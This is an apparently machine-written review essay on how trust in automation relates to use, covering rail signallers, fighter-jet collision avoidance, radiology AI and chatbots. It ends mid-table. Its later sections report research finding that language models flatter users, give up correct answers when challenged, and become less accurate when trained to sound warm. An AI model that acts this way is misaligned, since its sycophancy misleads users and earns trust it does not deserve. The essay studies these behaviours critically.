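Pressure in San Francisco for local control over driverless cars has come partly from the deaths of animals hit by Waymo's cars. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that these deaths set off protests and that Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities. Waymo responded by citing its much lower rate of injury crashes, which counts only injuries to people. If lawmakers agreed to Fielder's proposal, most voters in many places would never have taken a driverless ride.

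## Workplaces, clinics and chatbots: when trust and use diverge

Someone who distrusts a driverless taxi can take another car, but workers often can't refuse a system so easily, because their employer installs it and leaves them to decide only how much to let it do. Some use a system every day despite having a low opinion of it, which weakens the claim that adoption needs trust.

### Rail signallers

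Software has set train routes on parts of the British rail network for decades. The software, called Automated Route Setting (ARS), follows the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. The signaller can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it from experience.

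Researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and the observer noted what the signaller was doing every five seconds. Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements, including "I trust ARS".

Only one of the 21 chose to work without ARS, although overall trust was neutral and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. They all agreed that it did well when trains ran normally, but most thought it coped badly with disruption and was less competent than they were.

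Trust had more to do with how often the signallers overrode ARS. They spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, with a range of 1% to 19%. The researchers compared signallers who had worked at the same desk at the same time of day, and so with almost the same traffic. The eight who intervened least trusted ARS more than the five who intervened most, and said they understood it better and found it more predictable. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was, whereas competence mattered most to Muir and Moray's dairy operators. This is probably because Muir and Moray varied the pump's competence, while all the signallers worked with the same software.

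This evidence is weak, though. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour, and about three of those 57 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. They found nine, so some of the differences are probably real, but any one of them could be due to chance. Causation may also run the other way, since a signaller who steps in often may see more of the moments when ARS was about to choose badly. One signaller, observed at the same desk on two trouble-free days, intervened far more on one day than on the other, which a lasting attitude can hardly explain.

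The researchers treat interventions as disuse, which is fair only if ARS would have done as well as the signaller, and nobody checked that. A signaller who leaves ARS alone on a normal afternoon and takes over during disruption may have well-calibrated trust. Because the researchers questioned each signaller only once, they could not see whether anyone's trust changed. The best evidence on how trust changes comes from fighter pilots.

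### Pilots and the system that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, says the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and starts a recovery at the last instant. Pilots need it when they black out under acceleration, lose their sense of which way is up or fixate on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

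Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2021), in *Distrust of Automation*, trace the system's development back to 1983 or earlier and say that it met "fierce resistance" from pilots. The Air Force did not put it into service until September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Brill and colleagues treat the delay as a case in which distrust led to deaths, but they don't show how much of the delay pilots caused. The system also could not have worked in its present form in 1983, because it relies on GPS, which did not become fully operational until 1995.

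Brill and colleagues' other example is weaker. In 2015 a Black Hawk helicopter crashed into the Gulf of Mexico in fog at night, killing seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen. The crew had set up an automatic hover but engaged it far too late. Brill and colleagues present this as reluctance to use automation, but the crew died, so nobody could ask them what they thought of it. Disoriented pilots might trust an automatic hover and still not realise in time that they need it.

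#### What changed the pilots' minds

Once Auto-GCAS was in service, researchers surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots for three years. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
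| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, early errors made them unsure of it, and some units flew with it switched off. An early rescue raised trust, and pilots liked the pair of chevrons on their display that showed when the system was about to act, because this made it predictable. They also blamed hardware problems for its faults, which helped protect its reputation. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) analysed that year's interviews in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Moderate trust may well be the right amount for a new system with early faults.

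Lyons says the tipping point was a video of the system saving a student pilot, which became "kind of legendary". Pilots also became familiar with the recovery manoeuvre because instructors had them use a related function to trigger a recovery by hand. By the third year the system was part of the pilots' curriculum, and a fix was on the way for unwanted activations, which had been a growing worry.

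The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. If so, when trust was at its highest, about two thirds of them had still never felt it act. By AFRL's count it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020, which is fewer than two rescues a year since 2014. Pilots were therefore much like taxi passengers, who cannot tell from their own rides whether a car is safe. But unlike a passenger reading a crash statistic, a pilot who watches the video sees the rare event that matters.

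The three years of data can't separate the video's effect from those of training, better engineering and growing familiarity, which all came at the same time. The number of respondents also fell by almost half, and the pilots who stopped answering may have been those who disliked the system. Still, the explanation is consistent with *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, which found that test pilots' trust in the same system depended on unwanted activations being rare, on recoveries resembling what a pilot would do, and on training. Unwanted activations matter a great deal to pilots because the aircraft can start flying itself in the middle of an attack.

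The same pilots give less direct evidence that trust affects use. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* fitted a version of Davis's technology acceptance model to a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, and found a strong relationship between how useful they thought the system was and how they used it. A pilot who distrusts the system would presumably rate its usefulness low, since its usefulness depends on whether it works, but usefulness and trust are separate measures.

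Distrust limited use in the units that flew with Auto-GCAS off, but the Air Force adopted the system while many pilots still had doubts. Adoption then gave pilots the experience and the stories, including a filmed rescue, that raised their trust.

High trust raised a new question about how pilots would use the display cue. Ho and colleagues warned that it could change how pilots fly, and Lyons reports that by the third year pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, which means diving to fire at targets on the ground. Because the cue shows how close to the ground is too close, it may help a pilot pull out safely or tempt a pilot to go closer.

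### Doctors and the AI's second opinion

Radiologists usually have more freedom than pilots or signallers, because they can read an AI's prediction and ignore it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists use these predictions. They recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that read scans remotely, and had them assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions, in random order: the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both.

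Because there is no definitive test for most of the conditions, Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They scored the AI by how well it ranked patients who had a condition above patients who did not, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal reader who combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88.

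When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Their estimates got better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain. By contrast, the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists'.

#### Two mistakes in combining opinions

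Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which they call automation neglect, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came largely from the same X-ray. A simplified version of their model shows how the errors interact:

$O_{\text{after}} = O_{\text{before}} \times r^{\,b}$

$O$ is the odds that the patient has the condition, before and after the doctor sees the AI's prediction. The ratio $r$ is how many times as often the AI gives that prediction for patients with the condition as for patients without it. The weight $b$ is 1 for someone who reasons correctly and below 1 for someone who gives the AI's prediction too little weight.

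In an invented example, a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% (odds of 0.43), and the AI's warning is four times as common in patients who have pneumonia as in those who don't. The warning should raise the doctor's estimate to 63%. A doctor who gives it half weight ($b = 0.5$) reaches only 46%, and might not treat. Now suppose the AI is reacting mostly to a shadow the doctor has already noticed, so that among patients with such a shadow the warning is only 1.5 times as common in those with pneumonia. The estimate should then be 39%, but a doctor who still uses four at half weight again reaches 46%. Weighing every warning this way makes the doctor underreact when the warning adds new information and overreact when it mostly reflects what the doctor has already seen.

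Low trust does not seem to be the main cause. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. The doctors could believe that a system was good without knowing how much to change their minds when it disagreed with them. A campaign to raise their trust might increase $b$ but would not fix the double counting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

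*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight, in an experiment where the AI offered a plain recommendation rather than a probability.

#### The same question in a working hospital

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Between 2019 and 2022, the radiologists' hospital system had introduced an AI tool cleared by the US regulator. When the tool found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert.

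Radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. Their trust may have caught up with the tool's performance, or they may have stopped questioning its findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations.

In earlier studies, AI tools for this condition found 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. Suppose one scan in ten shows a clot. Such a tool would flag about 21 of every 100 scans, and about 13 of those flags would be false. Doctors who rejected only 12% of the flags would be accepting many false alarms. A 12% rejection rate would be right only if the tool correctly cleared about 98.7% of scans without a clot. The hospital's tool may be that good, but a falling rejection rate isn't enough to establish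 that.

Doctors also varied widely. Even after five years, some rejected half of the tool's positive findings and others accepted nearly all. Doctors who looked at a moderate share of the alerts, hovering over 26% of them, agreed with the tool 91% of the time, compared with 81% for both those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the tool and the 45% group examined it closely. If so, doctors with the same agreement rate may have quite different attitudes to the tool.

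Doctors can also rely too much on a system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study in which 259 clinicians saw predictions chosen because they were wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% with the wrong predictions. When the system withheld its wrong predictions, they were right 55% of the time, but more often failed to treat patients who needed it.

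### Barriers that more trust would not remove

CheXNet, an AI model released in 2017, detects pneumonia on X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, and a hospital can run it for free in under a second per scan. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* contrasts this with record demand for human radiologists. High demand is only indirect evidence of low uptake, since a hospital can use AI and still need more doctors. But Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, said in a Radiological Society of North America press release (RSNA, 2025) that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence" and missing AI's full potential.

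A lack of trust may not fully explain slow uptake, since a hospital might leave a tool unused even if every doctor trusted it completely.

Liability can limit the use of an AI system even when it performs well. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) reports interviews with clinicians about software that would check X-rays to see whether a feeding tube, passed through the nose into the stomach, is in the right place. Clinicians saw that full automation could save them time, but the software would then have to take "full responsibility" for the assessment, which raises legal and regulatory problems. As long as a doctor is responsible for the result, the doctor has a reason to look at the X-ray anyway, so the software saves little time. The interviewees also worried that a junior doctor might not dare to overrule the software.

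Workflow is a separate obstacle. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of another hospital's clot-detection tool, which found that reporting was no faster and patient visits were no shorter nine months after the tool was introduced. An accurate tool can still fail to save time if the scan was not causing the delay.

Payment is another reason a hospital may not buy an AI that its managers trust entirely. If the hospital earns the same fee for a scan with or without AI, the AI has to save time or improve results to justify the cost of its licence. In Agarwal's experiment, AI on average left accuracy unchanged and made reading about 4% slower, adding some seven seconds to a reading of under three minutes.

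Distrust may still matter in medicine, but a count of unused tools can't measure it. To isolate distrust, a researcher would need to find hospitals where doctors are allowed to use a tool, it costs them nothing, and it saves them work, and then see who still refuses.

### Chatbots: use without much trust

Generative AI has reached more than a billion people, though many of them say they don't trust it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% said they used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it (reported in Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026, *What Users Think of Generative AI*).

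Both figures come from the same respondents, so they set a lower and upper limit on how many people use AI without trusting it. At most 46% can be both regular users and willing to trust AI, so at least 20% of all respondents use it regularly without being willing to trust it. That is three in ten regular users, and the share could be as high as eight in ten if nearly everyone who distrusts AI also uses it. Even the lowest share is too large for "people do not use what they do not trust" to be true as a general rule.

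A weakness of the comparison is that the two questions may not be about the same thing. McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025), in *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, distinguish trust in the data a model learned from, trust in how the model works, and trust in the people who built it. Someone might rely on a chatbot to tidy up a letter but tell a survey that they don't trust AI because they think the chatbot's maker will misuse their private information. This person's trust and use do not conflict. Programmers are a clearer case of conflict because, as Baltes and colleagues noted, many distrust the accuracy of the assistants they have adopted.

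App reviews suggest what annoys people who already use chatbots. Hossain and colleagues analysed 17,012 reviews of six apps, written between September 2025 and May 2026. Reviews about advertising were 91% negative, those about logging in 89%, those about unreliable servers 83% and those about subscription prices 73%. These problems would put off even someone who trusted the answers completely. But the method was poor at recognising abstract themes such as trust and privacy, so the results can't show that users care less about them. The reviews also come only from people who installed an app, so they leave out anyone whom distrust kept away.

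People may follow advice that they doubt. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, had 15 people set up a computer with help from a chatbot that, without their knowledge, gave some bad security advice. Eight followed all of it and four followed some. Participants tended to resist the bad advice when it contradicted what they knew and to accept it when the subject was unfamiliar. The sample is tiny, and participants had little to lose because the computer was not their own. Their behaviour still shows that distrust does not protect a user who has nothing to check an answer against.

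### How much trust does use require?

A small model with invented numbers can explain why a person would use a chatbot they distrust but refuse a taxi they trust far more. Let $p$ be the user's estimate of the probability that the system gets a task right. Doing the task without the system takes $h$ minutes. An unnoticed failure is as bad as losing $L$ minutes, and checking the result takes $k$ minutes and catches every failure.

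Someone who uses the system without checking loses $(1-p)L$ on average. This is better than doing the task by hand if

$p > 1 - h/L$

Someone who checks spends $k$ minutes, and does the task by hand after all if the system has failed, for an average of $k + (1-p)h$. This is better than doing it by hand from the start if

$p > k/h$

People gain by using the system if $p$ is above either threshold.

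| Task | By hand ($h$) | Unnoticed failure ($L$) | Checking ($k$) | $p$ needed without checking | $p$ needed with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a routine email | 20 | 30 | 2 | 33% | 10% |
| Summarising a report before a decision | 60 | 3,000 | 20 | 98% | 33% |
| Reading an X-ray that a doctor must sign | 3 | 100,000 | 3 | 99.997% | 100% |
| Taking a driverless taxi | 30 | 20,000,000 | Impossible | 99.99985% | – |

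Someone who thinks a chatbot botches four emails out of five should still use it, because they can spot and reject a bad email at a glance. The same person would truthfully say in a survey that they don't trust it. The taxi passenger can't check the ride before taking it, and a failure would kill them, so they need to believe that the car fails fewer than about 1.5 times in a million trips. A passenger who thinks it fails once in 100,000 trips trusts the taxi far more than the chatbot, but should still refuse the ride.

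The X-ray row shows what liability does. If the doctor has to read the whole image anyway, checking takes as long as doing the task, and no amount of trust makes the software a time-saver. (The model covers tools that replace work. A second opinion can be worth having even if it saves no time.)

Employers and a lack of alternatives lower the thresholds. If a manager adds $m$ minutes to working by hand, through reprimands or paperwork, the threshold with checking falls to $(k-m)/h$. For the email, a two-minute penalty lowers it to zero, so staff would use a system they believed never worked, and then redo everything. Zuboff's bank analyst, who distrusted the system and reworked most of its calculations by hand, came close to this. Without a good alternative, $h$ is large. Someone who would otherwise wait two days (960 working minutes) for a translator, and would lose 1,000 minutes from a bad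 translation, needs to believe only that the software is right 4% of the time.

Distrust should keep people from using a system when a failure would do far more harm than the system does good, they cannot easily check the result before it matters, they are free to refuse, and they have a tolerable alternative. All four conditions apply to a passenger deciding whether to take a driverless taxi. They also more or less applied to F-16 pilots in units that could fly with Auto-GCAS off, since the pilots could not preview a recovery and had always flown without the system. They do not all apply to signallers, because a poor routing decision mostly causes delay and signallers can usually step in before it takes effect. Signallers who distrust the system intervene more often, while chatbot users who distrust it check its answers more or report their distrust in surveys.

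In the model, people are more careful than they really are. Lee and See point out that people seldom calculate in this way. Checking also misses some failures, as the participants who followed bad security advice showed. Users who overrate their own checking will think they are in the last column of the table when they are in the one before it, where the trust required is much higher.

The thresholds also depend on the task rather than on the person or product. An office worker may let a chatbot draft emails but rightly refuse to let it pay invoices, while holding the same opinion of it in both cases. If this model of trust is roughly correct, distrust will matter more as people hand over longer jobs whose results are harder to check, even if the number of users keeps growing.

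## Tested ways of raising warranted trust at deployment

Lee and See, like Muir, aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", though a developer whose good system goes unused will be tempted to increase people's trust in it.

Most of Lee and See's other design advice concerns what to show people. Designers should show how the system has performed and how that depended on the situation. They can reveal its process by displaying intermediate results that operators can follow, and its purpose by explaining which uses it suits. Training should cover the same information. Unlike Muir, who wanted the human to have clearly greater authority, Lee and See would leave the final say in some time-critical decisions to the automation. Auto-GCAS, which takes over when a fighter pilot has blacked out, is a good example of why.

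Lee and See called this guidance tentative. Researchers have since tested many such measures and found that trust, calibration and use can change separately. A measure may raise trust without helping people tell good advice from bad, or raise use without changing trust.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are a popular way to show how an AI system works, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they raise trust. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) describe several of these experiments in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In a mushroom-picking task, people trusted an AI more when it highlighted the parts of the picture its answer was based on or showed similar examples. In another study, explanations made a model easier to interpret but did not raise trust or performance, and feedback on outcomes mattered more.

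Higher trust would not be enough, because a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation. In Raees and Papangelis's review, listing the features behind an answer or showing similar cases had no effect on whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. The measures that did help included getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", such as making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would have rejected the most effective ones.

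A confidence score is simpler than an explanation because it gives only the probability that an answer is right. Rezaeian and colleagues tested such scores on 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked alone on the first ten images and saw an AI's diagnosis for the next ten. For another ten, they also saw the probability the AI gave to each option. In the last two rounds, they also saw its estimate of where the tumour was. The AI was right 81% of the time.

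When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians' trust was 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than in the round without probabilities. Their agreement with the AI was 0.19 points lower, and they spent about 50% longer on the image. A probability of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. Rezaeian and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that high scores substantially increased trust.

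The experiment is weak evidence on whether the clinicians diagnosed better. The results list a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with high scores as significant and an 8.7-point fall with low scores as not significant, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Everyone also went through the rounds in the same order, and the images with low scores were probably harder to read, which would have slowed the clinicians down regardless of what the screen showed.

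A confidence score should still lower trust in doubtful answers. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of the images where its score is high and 65% of those where it is low, with equal numbers of each, and a doctor alone is right on 75% of both. The doctor would be right on 80% of the images by always following the AI, but on 85% by following it only when its score is high and using their own judgment on the rest.

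Showing an AI's confidence scores helps only if they are accurate and people act on them. Raees and Papangelis report that showing an AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. But Rezaeian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pilots who saw continually updated confidence information were less likely to follow a decision aid blindly.

### Letting people adjust the result

People who see an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when it does better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a remedy that does not require removing the mistakes. They asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

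In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it. The figure was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among people who could overrule ten of the twenty. People with some control also made smaller errors, because more of them relied on the model.

People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by ten, five and two percentiles respectively.

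Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they thought the model was and how confident they were in it, and found no notable differences between the groups in either experiment. The option to adjust therefore seems to have increased use without increasing trust, an effect that a survey of trust would have missed.

An adjustment of two percentiles can only slightly reduce an average error of 17.5, so these participants gained a feeling of control more than actual control. The option to adjust helped them because the model forecast better than they did. The same option could make people rely on a bad adviser. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier, non-expert participant if they could modify them. A deployer should therefore check that the system does better than its users alone before offering this kind of control.

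Correcting clear mistakes is a different experience from adjusting a forecast. In Honeycutt and colleagues' image experiment, correcting mistakes gave people a worse view of the AI, though their trust ratings were not significantly lower.

### First trials, training and warnings

People who never use a system cannot learn from experience that it works, so a required trial could reach people whom publicity does not. Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment in effect tested how to design such a trial. They required 818 people to use the model for ten forecasts, either unchanged or with adjustments. Participants then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

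People who had adjusted the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who had used the model unchanged. They were also more likely to believe that the algorithm was superior and to choose an algorithm for the second round. So control during a trial can change people's opinion of a system as well as their use of it. People whose adjustments had been limited also made better forecasts in the second round than people who could change the forecasts freely.

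Evidence from more realistic trials is weaker. Neither Jieun Lee's driving study nor the surveys of F-16 pilots had a comparison group without the experience, so other causes may explain part of the gain in trust.

An instructor can be most useful when a system fails early, before people have seen enough successes to outweigh the failure. The instructor could explain that this kind of failure is known and have them continue. The trial should also include some of the system's hard cases, because people who see only successes may later trust it too much.

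Training can also teach people when to trust a system. Lee and See describe a study in which air traffic controllers were taught that a decision aid was more reliable in some situations than in others, which made their trust more appropriate. In another study, pilots who knew that a display of predicted flight paths was not fully reliable divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data. A display can also show how reliable its sources are. When researchers showed reliable and unreliable sources at different brightness levels, people gave more weight to the reliable ones.

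Training may reduce overall trust, which can be the right result. Haritz and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about AI tended to have less trust in systems whose workings they could not see. The researchers propose teaching students to use a simple model, then modify it, then build their own, so that students learn where errors come from. Haritz and colleagues have not tested whether students who learn this way trust AI systems more accurately.

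The original experiments on algorithm aversion showed that a good system can lose users when people see its errors. If a company kept quiet about those errors, though, users would discover them by accident, and some would rely on the system where it fails. Later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest disclosing the errors and letting users adjust the system slightly. Everyone in those experiments knew the model's average error, and around 70% of those who could adjust it a little still chose it.

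### When a model expresses doubt or admits a mistake

A chatbot can express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included a first-person phrase of doubt, people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "it's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

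The phrases of doubt therefore lowered trust and improved results, which is a gain by Lee and See's standard. The gain depends on where the doubt appears, because if a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check.

An apology or a promise to do better can restore trust after a mistake, depending on when it comes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested this in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), with 319 people and a robot that guided them out of a simulated office building. Either message could repair trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not if it came straight after the mistake. Neither message made the robot a better guide, so a designer could use one to win back trust that the robot no longer deserved.

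Chatbots may also admit to mistakes they have not made. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one language model. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to flatter the user to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong one. By the end, the objective version still had 81.9% of the answers right, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most flattering version.

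In an invented example, two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, and a user challenges every answer. Both withdraw 18 of their 20 wrong answers. The first also withdraws 8 right answers, so 18 of its 26 withdrawn answers (69%) were wrong. The second also withdraws 72 right answers, so 18 of its 90 withdrawn answers (20%) were wrong. That is the same as its overall error rate, so its apologies don't help the user tell which answers were wrong, even though it apologizes more often.

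### Trust that better performance has not earned

Flattery can raise trust in a system that gives worse advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of online posts about personal conflicts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

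They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either did or did not tend to approve of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving chatbot became about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, people rated the approving responses 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again.

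Nobody can check advice about a quarrel against a correct answer. But in the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in conflicts where the online community had judged someone in their position to be in the wrong, and the AI's approval raised trust in these cases too. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce its effect on their judgment, and neither did giving the AI a neutral, machine-like style, so a label or a change of tone is unlikely to solve the problem.

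Naveed and Fain found a similar gap between accuracy and approval. They assigned each of 200 people to one of the four versions of their model to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. People trusted the objective version less than the baseline (3.73 compared with 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful and less satisfying. The most flattering version, which had given up almost all its right answers under pressure, did not differ significantly from the baseline in trust.

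Participants may have rated the objective version lower because of its manner, not its accuracy. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, and they measured accuracy and trust in different tasks, so nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred wrong answers. Still, participants could not see which version was more reliable, and their trust did not reflect reliability. Making the model more flattering than the baseline did not increase trust, perhaps because the baseline was already quite flattering.

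Warmth can make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models to respond more warmly and then tested them on factual and medical questions. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11.9 points more often when the user's message expressed sadness. Versions of two of the models trained to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the extra errors.

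Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure users' trust, but other researchers have linked it to warmth. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites studies in which warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did and nudged people to accept an AI's answers when they were uncertain. Together, these results suggest that training a chatbot to be warmer could make people trust it more while making it wrong more often. The effect on trust is not universal. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), only seven participants mentioned a chatbot's warmth in their comments, and four of them disliked it. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful.

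Appearance had similar effects long before chatbots. Lee and See describe experiments in which images affected trust without improving the advice. More realistic images increased people's trust in software that pointed out targets, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures.

A deployer who judges success by satisfaction scores or repeat visits will reward flattery along with quality. If developers also train the model on users' approval, it may learn to flatter users more. Deployers need a separate accuracy test to tell whether a rise in trust is related to the system's performance.

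### Assurance from outside

Some systems, such as driverless taxis, fail too rarely for users to judge their safety themselves, even with a good display. For their trust to be warranted, it has to rest on the judgment of someone with better evidence, such as an independent researcher, a certifier or a regulator.

Waymo has received favourable outside evaluations, including one from the insurers' institute IIHS. Yet the poll in Toronto four months later suggests that such findings had reached or persuaded few people there. An evaluation can raise trust only if people hear about it, believe the evaluator and think the result applies to their own streets.

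A certificate is easier to notice than a study, but it can mislead people if the certifier checks little. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) examined the privacy seals that websites display. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, and a seal is most useful to a site that people would otherwise have reason to doubt. Seals from a rival with somewhat stricter requirements seemed to have slight positive value. A certificate for an AI system would have the same problem if its makers could get one without passing a demanding test.

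Legislators sometimes hope that regulation will increase the use of AI as well as prevent harm. One purpose of the EU AI Act, stated in Article 1, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The idea is that people will use AI more readily if they know the law requires it to be safe.

In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, about three quarters of people said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurance mechanisms such as reliability monitoring and independent oversight. Yin and colleagues linked trust to choosing an automated taxi, and the trust they studied included confidence in the authorities that regulate the taxis. Haritz and colleagues argue that standards and regulation helped bring public confidence in earlier technologies closer to how safe those technologies actually were.

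But this evidence consists of people's predictions about their own behavior, a correlation and an interpretation of history, and none of it shows that a law increased the use of an AI system. A direct test would compare the use of one product in places with and without the new rules, before and after they took effect.

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticise the hope that the Act will lead citizens to trust AI. They argue that the law treats an AI system as trustworthy if experts judge its risks acceptable, whereas trust depends on what the public thinks. People could therefore distrust a system that complies with the law, or trust it because it complies even though it poses risks they would not accept. The researchers consider it uncertain whether the Act can produce trust in this way.

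Who does the checking also matters. Under the Act, the maker of software that screens job applicants assesses its own compliance. Self-assessment may make a careful company more careful, but it gives a sceptical applicant little new evidence.

Regulation can also lead people to use a system without trusting it. A passenger might board a driverless taxi because they expect the regulator to shut down a dangerous operator. That is a good reason to ride, but the passenger's confidence depends on the regulator and may disappear if enforcement weakens.

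The Act's aim of improving AI literacy could also reduce the use of some systems. Haritz and colleagues note that the Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harms. People who learn about those risks may stop using a poor product, and a regulator who counted only uptake would record that as a failure.

### Finding the broken link

Each of these methods acts on a different step between a system's performance and its use, so before choosing a method, a deployer needs to take four separate measurements to find which step is failing.

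The deployer measures performance by comparing the system's results with the truth, and with what the same people achieve without it. To measure perceived performance, the deployer can ask people how many results out of 100 they think the system gets right, and how many they would get right themselves. Their answers are in the same unit as the performance data, so the deployer can see how far off people are. Trust ratings don't share that unit, so trust needs its own questionnaire, with separate questions about the product, its maker and what happens after a failure. The deployer should ask all these questions of people who refuse the system as well as those who use it.

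Evaluators measure use from records of what people did. The most informative records include the answer each person gave before seeing the system's, which shows when the advice changed a decision for better or worse.

| What the measurements show | Where the problem lies | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The system does worse than people do without it | Actual performance | Improve the system or restrict its use, and leave the distrust alone |
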